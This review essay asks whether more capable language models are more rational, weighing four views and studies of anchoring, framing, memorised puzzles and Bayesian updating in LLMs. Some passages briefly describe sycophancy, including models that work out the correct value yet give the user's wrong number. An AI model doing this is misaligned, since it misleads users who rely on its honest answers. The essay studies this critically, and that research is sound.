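Researchers disagree about whether intelligence reduces anchoring, because even similar studies have produced conflicting results. Several teams have found, like Stanovich and West, that more intelligent people are no better at ignoring an anchor, but Bergman and colleagues found in 2010 that people with higher scores on the CRT and a general ability test were less susceptible. The sunk-cost effect, the tendency to persist with something because of what one has already put into it, was unrelated to ability in the 2008 studies. In later work, both CRT scores and crystallised intelligence (acquired knowledge) predicted it well.

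Professional experience with numbers does not remove framing effects either. A sample of 259 certified public accountants showed these effects on problems about disease and business, as did the 648 students who took the same tests.

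## Four views of what capability does to rationality in AI

Writers on AI disagree about whether capable systems are more rational, much as psychologists disagree about whether intelligent people are less biased. Four positions cover most of the debate: capability makes systems more rational, the two are separate traits, capability makes some errors worse, or rationality depends on training. Hardly anyone defends one of these as a complete theory, and several of their defenders were mainly interested in other questions, such as whether a powerful AI would pursue a single goal.

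### Capability brings rationality

The basic argument is that nobody can act well in a complicated world without a fairly accurate idea of what will happen next. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, turned a version of this into a theorem. They consider an environment with a finite number of states, where each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent receives goals with up to $n$ sub-goals, such as "repair the machine, or find an engineer and report the fault". Suppose it achieves every such goal at least $(1-\delta)$ times as often as the best possible agent would. Then its choices alone reveal an estimate $\hat{P}$ of every transition probability $P$, with an error of at most

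$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof relies on giving the agent either-or choices. For example, a robot that must open a sticky door ten times could have to commit in advance to one of two ways of succeeding, either that the door jams at most three times or that it jams more than three times. A competent robot will pick the more likely one. Repeating this with other thresholds shows where the robot's choice changes, and therefore how often it expects the door to jam.

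The theorem assumes only that the agent is competent, not that it is rational. The original version also required an agent that never acts at random and can see the whole state of its environment, which rules out most uses of language models. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed both requirements.

The guarantee is loose for rare events. Suppose $n = 101$ and an agent succeeds half as often as the best possible one. For an event with a true probability of 50%, the error is at most 10 percentage points. For an event with a true probability of 0.1%, it is at most about 0.6 points, so the agent could believe the event is about seven times as likely as it is and still meet the standard. Base-rate problems about rare diseases depend on probabilities this small. The theorem also gives no guarantee for agents that only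 pursue goals they must reach with their next action, and answering exam questions one at a time is arguably closer to that than to running a long project. Finally, the theorem covers the probabilities implied by an agent's choices, and the same agent might state different ones if asked directly.

Incoherent beliefs should also make models perform worse. A planner that puts the chance of a server failure at 30% when budgeting and 5% when scheduling will buy a backup but leave no time to install it. Rewarding models for finished projects would then discourage such inconsistency. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) state a testable version of this view, that larger and more capable models should update their beliefs more consistently with Bayes' theorem.

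If capability brings rationality, bias and incoherence should keep shrinking as models improve, even where no developer has worked on them. The view would be less plausible if new models were far better than old ones at long tasks but changed their probability estimates just as much when someone reworded a question.

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argues the opposite, that the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behaviour tends to be. He calls this the hot mess theory. By "coherent" he means acting as if in pursuit of one consistent goal, not obeying the laws of probability. He argues that this is a very strong constraint, and that it gets harder to satisfy as a system becomes more complex. His evidence was a pilot study in which 11 researchers he knew ranked animals, people, organisations and models by intelligence or by coherence. He admits that intelligent agents may only look incoherent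 because observers understand fewer of their reasons. The theory is more about goals than beliefs, so a system's goals could become less consistent while its forecasts improved.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) replaces these opinions with a measurement. It splits a model's error into bias, the tendency to be wrong in the same way every time, and variance, the inconsistency between attempts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

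Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. A forum critique, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that a model with almost no error can count as highly incoherent on this definition. Suppose a weak model has a squared bias of 0.20 and a variance of 0.10, while a strong model has 0.01 and 0.03. The strong model has lower bias and lower variance, yet its incoherence is 75%, compared with 33% for the weak model. Rising incoherence in this sense is therefore not evidence that capability makes beliefs worse.

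### Ability and rationality are separate traits

This view applies Stanovich's account of human bias to AI. He argues that a bias comes from a disposition, such as not checking one's first answer, and that greater ability does not fix it. When an interviewer asks him about AI in *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI*, he discusses whether human-like machines might come to change their own values, but he does not extend his account of bias to AI.

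But the interview contains the best argument for it. Stanovich points out that items on intelligence tests often have no enticing wrong answer, and that their instructions try to remove ambiguity. Bias problems have enticing wrong answers and leave people to work out what the question is about. Many capability benchmarks resemble intelligence tests in these respects, so a model could improve on them without acquiring the habit of looking for traps.

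A forum post, *We Shouldn't Expect AI to Ever be Fully Rational*, reaches a similar position by a different argument. It argues that training on text rewards a model for imitation, not for being right. A language model that learns chess from records of games earns the same reward whether the player it is predicting wins or loses. Rational behaviour is then "incidental", one of many things the model can imitate, and the model may switch from imitating a careful reasoner to imitating somebody angry. A more capable model would imitate a careful reasoner better, but not necessarily more often.

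Commenters on the post replied that training text often contains the result of some reasoning but not the steps. To predict the result, a model has to find a method that works, and that method need not imitate anything. The argument about chess is also weaker for today's reasoning models, because their post-training rewards correct answers. The post's author accepts that irrational failures become rarer as models improve and doubts only that they will reach zero in time, which is a milder claim than a full separation of capability and rationality.

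*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) separates capability from rationality on different grounds, arguing that language models learn how language behaves and do not form beliefs about the world. In its words, "Scale delivers coverage and interpolation, not epistemic access." The world-model theorem poses a problem for this position because, if a system reliably completes long tasks in an environment, its behaviour must contain a good deal of information about that environment, whether or not we call that information belief.

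If the human pattern carries over, a bias should be about as large in strong models as in weak ones when the prompt gives no hint that the question might trigger it. A warning to set prior beliefs aside should help strong models more than weak ones. If bias fell steadily with capability even without a hint, that would count against the view.

Another test is whether bias shrinks as a model thinks longer. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, reasons that it should if thinking tokens work like human deliberation, but that capability benchmarks don't justify assuming this. On Stanovich's account, extra thinking helps only if the model uses it to check its first answer rather than elaborate on it.

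### Capability makes some errors worse

Base models learn to predict what people write, including their mistakes. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) hypothesise in *Inverse Scaling* that this actively trains models to behave in undesirable ways on many tasks.

A small calculation shows how. Suppose that whenever a certain question comes up in the training text, 70% of writers give the same wrong answer and 30% give the right one. If a model puts probability $q$ on the wrong answer, its average training loss is

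$$L(q) = -0.7 \ln q - 0.3 \ln (1-q)$$

The loss reaches its minimum of 0.61 at $q = 0.7$. A model that splits its probability evenly has a loss of 0.69, and one that puts 99% on the truth has a loss of 3.23. As the evenly split model gets better at its training task, it therefore becomes more likely to give the wrong answer.

This argument works best for base models on questions with no informative context. A large model can also tell a statistics textbook from a chat room and predict the right answer when the text is from the textbook. If post-training then steers the model towards writing like the textbook, greater skill at imitation helps.

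The other main argument is that more capable systems are better at justifying wrong answers. Chang (2026), in *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control*, considers a user who gives a wrong number and says they worked it out themselves. To agree, the model has to connect its own reasoning to that number, which is also difficult when the problem is hard. Chang concludes that weak models should give in less often on hard problems than on easy ones, because they can't construct the justification, while strong models can construct one for both.

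The weak point of this view is that a model can repeat a number from the prompt without reasoning or making excuses for it. Chang describes models that work out the right value, recognise that the user's number is wrong, and then give the user's number anyway. Research on people also offers little support, since later studies mostly failed to confirm Kahan's finding that numerate people are better at explaining away evidence they dislike.

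*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) claims more generally that larger models also "fail more confidently". This could be true without any loss of rationality. If one perfectly calibrated model is always 60% confident and another is always 95% confident, the second is more confident in each of its mistakes but makes far fewer of them.

If this view is right, mistakes common in human writing should become more frequent as base models grow. The prediction fails if the trend reverses at larger sizes, as McKenzie and colleagues note some similar trends do.

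### Training decides

On this view, capability has no single effect on rationality, because training removes the errors it penalises but not those it ignores or rewards. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (2023) holds that language models look irrational because people judge them by metrics that differ from their training goals. A biased answer may therefore fully meet the training goal.

For example, two reward schemes could produce equally knowledgeable models with very different calibration. Suppose a developer gives a model one point for each right answer and nothing otherwise. A model with a 10% chance of being right should then always guess, since declining to answer scores nothing. It loses no points for stating 90% confidence in that guess, so training does nothing to correct the overconfidence. If the developer instead penalises the model by its Brier score, the average penalty is 0.73 for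 stating 90% and 0.09 for stating 10%, so the model does best by reporting its real chance of being right.

Commercial incentives could lead developers to train models in ways that make them less rational. The forum essay *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* warns that developers will have reasons to train away their models' concerns about AI development, and that sycophancy may lead models to tell users what they want to hear. Neither problem goes away as models get more capable. A commenter on the essay adds that AI systems become superhuman where data or feedback is plentiful, as in games, maths and coding, and lag in areas such as philosophy. If so, we should expect models to judge evidence well mainly where people can check the answers.

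Training has several stages, which may matter to different degrees. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, distinguish three possible sources of bias, which are the original training on text, the example conversations used in post-training, and chance. If the biases come from the example conversations, different base models given the same conversations should end up with similar biases. If they come from the original training, each base model should keep its own pattern of biases whichever conversations it gets.

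This view can explain any error after the fact, because someone can say that training didn't penalise it enough. To test the view, researchers have to say in advance which errors a given training method penalises. The view then fails if heavily penalised errors survive, or if errors that training neither rewarded nor penalised disappear as models grow.

### Which views can be true together

For any one bias, measured in one way, the error rate can fall, stay level or rise with capability, so at most one of the first three views can be right about it. Each can be right about a different bias, but the strong claim that capability removes every epistemic error is incompatible with the other views.

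The "training decides" view is about causes, so it is compatible with any of these trends. Predicting text is a form of training, which makes the imitation argument a special case of this view. Rewarding systems for completing long projects would penalise incoherent planning, so capability and coherence would rise together. The views actually disagree about whether greater capability would bring rationality regardless of how developers produced that capability.

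Even the world-model theorem and the imitation argument can both be true of the same model. It may represent the world accurately, as its choices in long tasks would show, and still state a popular error because that is what people usually write.

### How far the human evidence carries over

Human studies compare people whose brains are built in much the same way, over a fairly narrow range of ability. The models that McKenzie and colleagues tested ranged over a factor of about 100,000 in training compute. A link too weak to notice among people could be obvious over such a range. Suppose ability and resistance to a bias correlate at $r = .10$ among people, and AI systems vary $k = 5$ times as widely. If the relationship is otherwise the same, the correlation among the AI systems is

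$$\frac{k r}{\sqrt{1 + (k^2 - 1)\,r^2}} = \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{1.24}} \approx .45$$

A substantial correlation in AI would not show that Stanovich is wrong about people, and his near-zero correlations are not a reason to expect the same in AI.

The models in such a comparison also differ in size, data and post-training, any of which could explain a change in bias. A newer model may have read more papers about the Linda bank-teller problem, and that kind of exposure would disqualify a human participant. Kraishan avoids these problems in two of his four model families by comparing a single model with thinking switched on and off. This is an advantage over human research, because psychologists cannot raise a volunteer's intelligence for an experiment.

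Models may not make human errors. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, found that the wrong answers of seven earlier models often differed from the usual human ones, and that the models were inconsistent from one response to the next. Kraishan's bias score is therefore positive when an irrelevant feature shifts a model's answers in the same direction as people's, and negative when it shifts them in the opposite direction. A model that overcorrects for an anchor lacks the human bias but still lets an irrelevant number affect its answer.

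It is also unclear what would count as a disposition in a language model. Psychologists treat open-mindedness as a fairly stable trait of a person. If a model can imitate either a careful reasoner or a careless one, as the forum post on rationality claims, its disposition may depend on the prompt as much as on the network.

Stanovich denies that rationality is a single underlying trait, even in people. In the interview he compares it to life stress, which is a sum of unrelated events such as divorce and job loss. He reports correlations with cognitive ability of .45 to .55 for probabilistic and scientific reasoning, and .25 to .35 for avoiding framing effects, anchoring and overconfidence. He now regrets publishing a composite score. He also says that someone with a strong myside bias on one topic won't necessarily show it on another, so it is better to study which beliefs provoke the bias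 than which people have it. The equivalent for AI would be to compare topics within a model before ranking models.

### When rationality tests resemble capability tests

Capability and rationality will correlate automatically if researchers measure both with the same kind of question. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) assembles questionnaires, tests and games from six domains of rationality research. Any such collection is likely to include puzzles with a single right answer, such as the bat-and-ball problem. Developers train models on many similar algebra problems, so a better score on that puzzle may show only that the model has become better at algebra.

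Definitions can cause the same trouble. One commenter on the forum post defined rationality as having habits of thought that are good at solving problems. By that definition, a more capable system is automatically more rational, and no experiment could show otherwise.

Imran and colleagues partly avoid the problem. They compare their measure of Bayesian updating with benchmark scores, but the measure itself doesn't need an answer key, because it tests whether a model's probabilities change in the way its other probabilities imply they should. Paired tests like Kraishan's don't need an answer key either.

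Measures without an answer key can give good scores to poor models. A model that gives the same answer to every question shows no framing effect and no anchoring. The critique of *The Hot Mess of AI* makes this point about the paper's definition of incoherence, under which a rock is extremely coherent. A weak model may therefore look unbiased because its answers barely depend on the question, and a stronger one may look worse because its answers depend on irrelevant details as well as relevant ones. The remedy is to also change something that should matter, such as the base rate, and check that the answer changes.

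The choice of tasks can favour the other views too. Tests built to be unrelated to ability will make rationality look separate from ability. McKenzie and colleagues ran a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse, and gave prizes to 11 of 99 submissions. Such a contest can show that these tasks exist, but not how common they are.

### Where the predictions differ

Three comparisons would do most to separate the views.

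| View | Mistakes common in human writing, as base models grow | An error nobody trained against, as assistants become abler, with no hint of a trap | Training that penalises one bias and leaves ability unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability brings rationality | Fewer | Shrinks | Little lasting change in any bias |
| Separate traits | About as many | Stays the same | Several biases shrink together, if the model learns to check its answers |
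| Capability worsens some errors | More | Grows, if defending it takes skill | No clear prediction |
| Training decides | As many as the text contains, so often more | Stays the same | That bias shrinks and the others mostly stay |

The "separate traits" and "training decides" views are the hardest to tell apart, because training can instil a disposition. They differ on how much training against one bias should reduce others. If a model's biases share a cause, such as a failure to check first answers, training it to resist anchoring should also reduce framing effects and base-rate neglect. If training works error by error, developers will have to address each bias separately.

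## Classic judgment biases in larger and longer-thinking models

Most classic judgment biases are weaker in larger language models than in smaller ones, though how much weaker depends on the bias. Letting models think for longer has reduced these biases less than the comparison with human deliberation would suggest. Recent models still show anchoring and framing effects, though in some tests the framing effect runs in the opposite direction to the human one.

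### Errors that grew before they vanished

The earliest evidence on model size comes from trick questions like the bat-and-ball problem. *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023) used 150 new variants of the three Cognitive Reflection Test items and 50 questions with a false premise, such as where whales have their gills. Assistants who did not know the hypothesis wrote the questions for the study, so models could not have memorised the answers.

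The smallest models, such as GPT-1, mostly gave wrong answers other than the tempting one. Larger models gave the tempting wrong answer more often: 56% of the time for BLOOM, 63% for LLaMA and 84.5% on average for the largest GPT-3 models. The trend reversed with ChatGPT, which answered 79.5% of the questions correctly, and GPT-4, which answered 97% correctly.

The early rise occurs because a model has to understand a question before it can give the intuitive wrong answer. Lack of knowledge doesn't explain GPT-3's mistakes, since its last version had every fact needed to spot the false premises but still accepted 72% of them. Telling it to think step by step raised its score on the reflection items only from 5% to 18%. But when Hagendorff and Fabi put 45 solved examples in the prompt, it got 77.5% of all the questions right, nearly matching ChatGPT. The model therefore already had most of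 the necessary ability, and something other than its size was limiting its performance. OpenAI did not publish what it changed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, but Hagendorff and Fabi think general training in step-by-step reasoning is the most likely explanation for the improvement.

### Forty-five models and eight biases

In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of model size on a much larger scale. They wrote 220 scenario templates with psychologists, filled them in with varied details, and collected more than 2.8 million answers from 45 models. Averaged over eight biases, the share of biased answers ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model.

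The paper's headline figure for the effect of model size is unreliable. The abstract says that models with more than 32 billion parameters can reduce bias "in 39.5% of cases", while the conclusion says they reduce it by up to 39.5%. These are different claims, and the results tables support neither. The number is exactly the difference between 57.3% and 17.8%, so it appears to be the percentage-point gap between the worst and best of the 45 models. Those two models differ in developer, data and post-training as well as size.

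Comparing sizes within one family is more informative. These are the shares of biased answers from four of the seven Qwen2.5 models:

| Parameters | Anchoring | Availability | Framing | Representativeness | All eight biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 44% | 36% | 70% | 57% | 57% |
| 7 billion | 42% | 20% | 64% | 53% | 39% |
| 32 billion | 28% | 5% | 40% | 60% | 31% |
| 72 billion | 24% | 2% | 44% | 60% | 31% |

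Availability bias means judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind, as when someone refuses to fly after hearing about a crash. It almost disappeared as the models grew. Representativeness bias, which means judging by resemblance to a stereotype, did not fall at all. The average across biases fell by nearly half as the models grew to 32 billion parameters, then stopped falling.

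The flat result for representativeness may be partly due to the questions. In one, a model had to say who was more likely to be a photographer: Benjamin, who had tattoos and a baggy designer shirt, or James, who was formally dressed. The answer marked as unbiased was that it could be either. But clothes are some evidence of occupation, so Benjamin is a reasonable guess if nothing else distinguishes the two men. A model that became better at using weak evidence would lose marks on this question.

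Another, broader weakness of the scoring is that Knipper and colleagues count an answer as biased if it matches the biased option, without checking what the model would have chosen if the biasing detail were removed. They also count an answer that fits none of the options as resisting the bias. Some of the improvement in the smallest models may therefore just be better reading comprehension.

Training models to reason affected framing bias more clearly than any other bias. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model gave biased answers to 40% of the framing questions, while two reasoning models built from the same base did so on 18% and 14%. Similar training reduced an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's biased answers on framing questions from 59% to 30%, but increased its answers showing confirmation bias from 8% to 22%. Across all the models, the ability to reason accounted for 22% of the variation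 in framing scores and less than 4% of the variation in scores for any other bias.

The paper's example of framing suggests why. The choice is between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. Subtracting 11 from 100 shows that the first surgeon has the higher success rate, 89%, and a model that writes out its working is likely to do that subtraction.

### Anchoring on new questions

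Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, wrote 100 new anchoring questions, with a language model drafting candidates and people selecting them. In 60 of them, the model first says whether a quantity is higher or lower than some number, such as whether Norway has more than 2,500 fjords, and then estimates it. For these the researchers used a standard index from psychology:

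$$\text{anchoring index} = \left|\frac{\text{median estimate after high anchor} - \text{median estimate after low anchor}}{\text{high anchor} - \text{low anchor}}\right|$$

An anchoring index of 0 means the anchors had no effect, and 1 means the estimates moved as far as the anchors did. People usually score between 0.4 and 0.6. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 0.62, GPT-4o scored 0.34, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.28.

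The other 40 questions each follow an unrelated remark. For example, a question about the weight of a pelican follows a remark that a slot machine stopped on 114. Across both kinds of question, the smallest model was clearly anchored on 60.5% of questions, GPT-4o on 27%, and two reasoning models on 22% and 25%. Most of the improvement therefore came between the smallest model and GPT-4o, before the step to reasoning models.

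On the slot-machine questions, the share anchored fell from 61% in the smallest model to 13% in GPT-4o and 5% in the better reasoning model. On the fjord questions, it fell only from 50% to 37% and then to about 32%. Some of the remaining effect on the fjord questions may be sensible, because people who ask whether a number is above 2,500 usually have a reason for picking 2,500, whereas a slot machine's number is irrelevant to the answer. However, the fall on the slot-machine questions may be slightly overstated, because Huang and colleagues measure how far the answer moved in either direction, and erratic answers from a small model inflate that measure.

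Greater knowledge may explain some of the apparent reduction in anchoring. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Owusu and Feldman in which models resisted anchors when they were confident and gave way when they were unsure, whether or not they were right. A model that knows more is sure of more answers, so it could look less biased without being any better at ignoring irrelevant numbers.

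### Giving the same model more time

Kraishan varied thinking itself, using 30 management scenarios from an existing benchmark. There were five scenarios for each of six biases: anchoring, framing, availability, confirmation bias, loss aversion (weighing losses more heavily than equal gains) and escalation of commitment (persisting because of what one has already invested). Each scenario has a control version and a version containing the manipulation, such as an anchor. Seven models answered every version ten times on a scale of 7 or 11 options, for 12,350 calls in all. The bias score is

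$$s = k \cdot \frac{\mu_T - \mu_C}{n-1}$$

where $\mu_T$ and $\mu_C$ are the average answers with and without the manipulation, $n$ is the number of options, and $k$ is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means movement in the human direction. If the average answer on an 11-option scale rises from 5.0 to 6.6 after a high anchor, the score is 0.16.

| Bias | Average score | 95% interval | Models leaning in the human direction |
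|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | +0.111 to +0.215 | 7 of 7 |
| Framing | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 | 0 of 7 |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | −0.914 to +0.031 | 0 of 7 |
| Confirmation | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 | 0 of 7 |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 | 0 of 7 |
| Availability | −0.035 | −0.068 to +0.005 | 1 of 7 |

Kraishan reports an anchoring effect of $d = 1.89$, which psychologists would normally consider very large. Here $d$ is the average score divided by its spread across models, thinking settings and scenarios, so it mostly shows how consistent the effect was. The shift itself was about a sixth of the scale.

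More thinking did not reduce any of these effects. In all four model families, the reasoning model's answers shifted slightly more than those of the version that answered directly, by 0.031 on average, but this difference could easily be chance ($p = .157$). Within each model, bias did not reliably fall as thinking tokens increased. Asking a model to restate every number in the prompt before answering lowered anchoring in all five scenarios, but only by about 9%, and with so few scenarios this could also be chance.

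The study tested less thinking than its settings suggest. Kraishan allowed up to 8,192 thinking tokens, but across the three settings that allowed thinking, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged between 437 and 620 and GPT-5.1 used about 117. DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen3 model did not keep to the limits and averaged between 1,320 and 1,620. Their thinking could not be turned off, and they averaged more than 1,000 tokens even when Kraishan asked for none. The study is therefore decent evidence that a few hundred tokens of thinking don't remove these biases, but it provides little evidence about much longer thinking.

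The study also used very few scenarios, only five per bias. Only the anchoring effect and the reversed framing effect are statistically reliable after correction for testing six biases. For loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation, all seven models showed effects in the same direction, but the results might have been different with other scenarios.

### Why a reversed bias is still a bias

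Suppose a model puts a project's chance of success at 60% when the prompt gives the number of similar projects that succeeded, and at 50% when it gives the number of those same projects that failed. This is the human framing bias. A second model has the opposite bias, answering 50% to the first prompt and 60% to the second. The wording changes each model's estimate by 10 points, though it should have no effect. An auditor who looked only for the human pattern would miss the second model's bias.

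Reversals can also cancel out in an average. A model that shifts by +0.3 on one scenario and −0.3 on another averages zero, although an irrelevant detail swayed it both times. Kraishan therefore also reports the size of the shift regardless of direction, which averaged between 0.24 and 0.30 in the OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen models. Random variation alone would produce a smaller shift. If single answers on an 11-option scale typically varied by one step, averages of ten answers would differ by about 0.04 by chance.

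Kraishan suggests that post-training may have taught models to avoid familiar human biases so strongly that they overcorrect. If so, the models have learned to react to certain kinds of prompts but not to ignore the irrelevant information in them. This is only a hypothesis, because the study did not compare models before and after post-training.

Kraishan notes that an agent that maximised expected value would also score negative on the loss aversion scenarios. Zero is therefore not clearly the rational score, and the largest reversal in the table may not be an error.

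### Conflicting results on framing

Other experiments from late 2026 find framing effects in the same direction as in people. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave models four choices like the disease problem, each in a gain version and a loss version. All six models answered without thinking first and picked the certain option less often when the prompt described losses. The gap was 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 41 for GPT-4o, 60 for the smaller GPT-4o-mini and 79 for Llama 4 Maverick. Students who had read little or nothing beyond the scenario showed a gap of 19 points, though this comparison is looser.

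Differences between models can't easily explain the conflict with Kraishan, whose non-reasoning models also showed the reversed effect. The tasks are a more likely cause, because one study used a choice between a sure thing and a gamble, while the other used graded judgments about management. A finding that models have or lack a framing bias may hold only for one type of question.

Reasoning does seem to matter for the gambles. Chandramouli and Gernand cite a comparison of 20 models by Ge and colleagues (2026), in which conversational models were sensitive to framing and reasoning models were not. This agrees with Knipper and colleagues' framing results.

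Giving models more facts about the options narrowed the gap in some of them. With four extra facts, GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 4, while GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 to 66. But most of the facts counted against the gamble, so they could have led a model to choose the certain option under either wording.

Framing also affects models' risk ratings, which are closer to beliefs than choices between gambles are. For *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 new scenarios about medical, financial, legal and career decisions. Some prompts gave the chance of a good outcome (say, 60%), and others gave the chance of not getting it (40%). The models' advice changed between "yes", "no" and "uncertain" in 32.4% of cases, though it almost never flipped from "yes" to "no". All seven models rated the action as riskier on average when the prompt mentioned failure.

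The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (released in 2026) and Gemini 3 Flash, did better than most, but both still changed their advice in 23% of cases. GPT-4o-mini did so in 63%, while GPT-5, at 33%, was no better than the older and smaller GPT-4.1-mini, at 29%. Capability, as measured by release date, therefore predicts this error only roughly. In a smaller test with three of the models, putting the probability into a standard form before asking for advice cut the changes from 34% to 7%. The models could evidently give consistent advice when the conversion was done for them, but they did not reliably do it themselves.

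### Memorised test items

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put 16 classic bias questions to 12 models from 2023 and 2024. Larger and newer models did much better on the ten questions about beliefs. Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten right, while the smaller version got five and the previous version got two. On the six questions about preferences, such as whether to gamble, the trend reversed, and larger models answered more like people. The gains on beliefs could reflect better reasoning or better recall, since a model can answer a famous question in its original wording from memory.

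A separate experiment by Bini and colleagues avoids the problem by using random numbers, which no model could have memorised. It gave models a chart of a series that drifts back towards its average and had them forecast the next values. If half of any deviation normally carries over to the next step, a reading of 20 above average should lead to a forecast of 10 above average. People tend to forecast that too much of the deviation will last, and the smaller models did too. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro were roughly right one step ahead. But these larger models made the same error as people when forecasting five steps ahead, a slightly harder task in which less than 1 of the 20 should remain.

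In *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) tested eight recent models, with and without written reasoning, on famous probability puzzles and disguised versions of them. With one exception, the models were almost perfect on the famous versions, but their scores fell by more than 20% on average on the disguised ones. On a set of 20 counterintuitive problems, most of them reworded or little known, average accuracy was 59%, compared with 96% on ordinary textbook exercises. ChatGPT 5.4 with thinking switched on scored highest on the counterintuitive set, at 84%, and models generally did much better on this set when they reasoned first.

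A disguised version of the Monty Hall problem shows how memory can cause an error. In the original, a car is behind one of three doors. The contestant picks a door, and the host opens another that he knows hides no car. Switching to the remaining door then wins two times in three. In the version by Avena and colleagues, the doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a "golden" sheep, which is the prize. The host cannot tell the two sheep apart. The contestant picks a door, and the host opens another that hides a sheep, which turns out to be the ordinary one.

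Each of the three things is equally likely to be behind the contestant's door at the start. If the golden sheep is there, the host always reveals the ordinary sheep. If the car is there, he reveals the ordinary sheep half the time. If the ordinary sheep is there, he can't reveal it. The golden sheep is therefore twice as likely as the car to be behind the contestant's door, so the contestant should stay. Several models answered "switch", which is the right answer to the famous version of the puzzle.

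The 20% fall is an imperfect measure of memorisation. Avena and colleagues found that stronger models sometimes recognised the source of a disguised puzzle, which would make the fall too small. A longer story may also be harder to follow, which would make the fall too large.

### Comparison with the human pattern

The pattern across biases only partly resembles the human one. Models improved most on reflection puzzles, both new and old, and performance on these puzzles correlates well with intelligence in people. Preferences are less similar, since larger models gave more human-like answers to the questions about gambles, which nothing in the human research would predict. The reversals in Kraishan's data also have no obvious human counterpart.

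Framing is the most useful comparison because experimenters show a model one version of a problem at a time, and intelligence hardly protects people from framing in that design. On the "separate traits" view, reasoning models should be as prone to framing as other models. Ge and colleagues found them less prone in the gambles they tested, which counts against a strict separation of ability and rationality. In Kraishan's scenarios, however, thinking did not help and may have pushed answers slightly further from the human direction.

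The same view predicts that a warning will help strong models most. Bini and colleagues told all 12 of their models to answer as a rational investor, and the share of rational answers rose by only about 4 percentage points on preference questions and 3 on belief questions. When they added a summary of the research on human errors and an instruction to avoid them, answers to three questions about gambles became considerably less rational. This is weak evidence against the prediction, because the models are now old and the results average strong and weak models together. The results do suggest that language models can have information about a bias and still show it, as people often do.

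## Whether probabilities fit together and respond to evidence

Bias experiments usually compare two answers that should be the same. Probability theory also governs how different answers should relate to one another, and researchers can check this without knowing which answers are true. On most of these tests, larger models contradict themselves less and update their probabilities more closely in line with Bayes' theorem. But recent models still often give probabilities that don't fit together when researchers ask the questions in separate conversations, and models can revise a probability in the right direction but by too much or too little.

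### The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient

Imran and colleagues devised the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC) to test whether a model revises a belief as far as its own other probabilities imply. They used base models and read the probability of each phrase directly from the network instead of asking for a number. One of their ten categories was novelists. For the pair Jane Austen and William Shakespeare, and the evidence "social observers", the procedure is:

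1. Prior: measure how probable the model finds each name after "My favourite author is".
2. Likelihood: complete that sentence with each name in turn, and measure how probable the model finds "social observers" after "I prefer reading".
3. Posterior: put the evidence first ("I prefer reading social observers. My favourite author is") and measure the probability of each name again.
4. Compare the actual change in the odds, from step 1 to step 3, with the change that step 2 requires.

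For two options $c_1$ and $c_2$ and evidence $x$, the two changes are

$$\Delta_{\text{expected}} = \log \frac{P(x \mid c_1)}{P(x \mid c_2)}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{observed}} = \log \frac{P(c_1 \mid x)}{P(c_2 \mid x)} - \log \frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)}$$

Suppose a model assigns the phrase "social observers" four times as much probability after Austen as after Shakespeare, and starts with odds of 1 to 2 for Austen over Shakespeare. Bayes' theorem requires it to multiply those odds by 4 when it sees the phrase, giving 2 to 1. If its odds only reach 1 to 1, the observed update is $\log 2 = 0.69$, half the expected update of $\log 4 = 1.39$.

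The BCC is the correlation between expected and observed updates over all 6,460 combinations of options, evidence and preceding conversation. It rose with size in all five model families, with one exception between the two largest GPT-2 models. These are the smaller and larger models for which Imran and colleagues give full figures:

| Family | Parameters (billions) | BCC | Slope of observed on expected updates |
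|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 → 1.6 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.35 → 0.33 |
| Pythia | 0.21 → 12 | 0.51 → 0.68 | 0.34 → 0.40 |
| Falcon 3 | 1.7 → 10.3 | 0.59 → 0.69 | 0.30 → 0.35 |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 → 8.0 | 0.66 → 0.74 | 0.38 → 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.1 → 14.8 | 0.67 → 0.74 | 0.39 → 0.48 |

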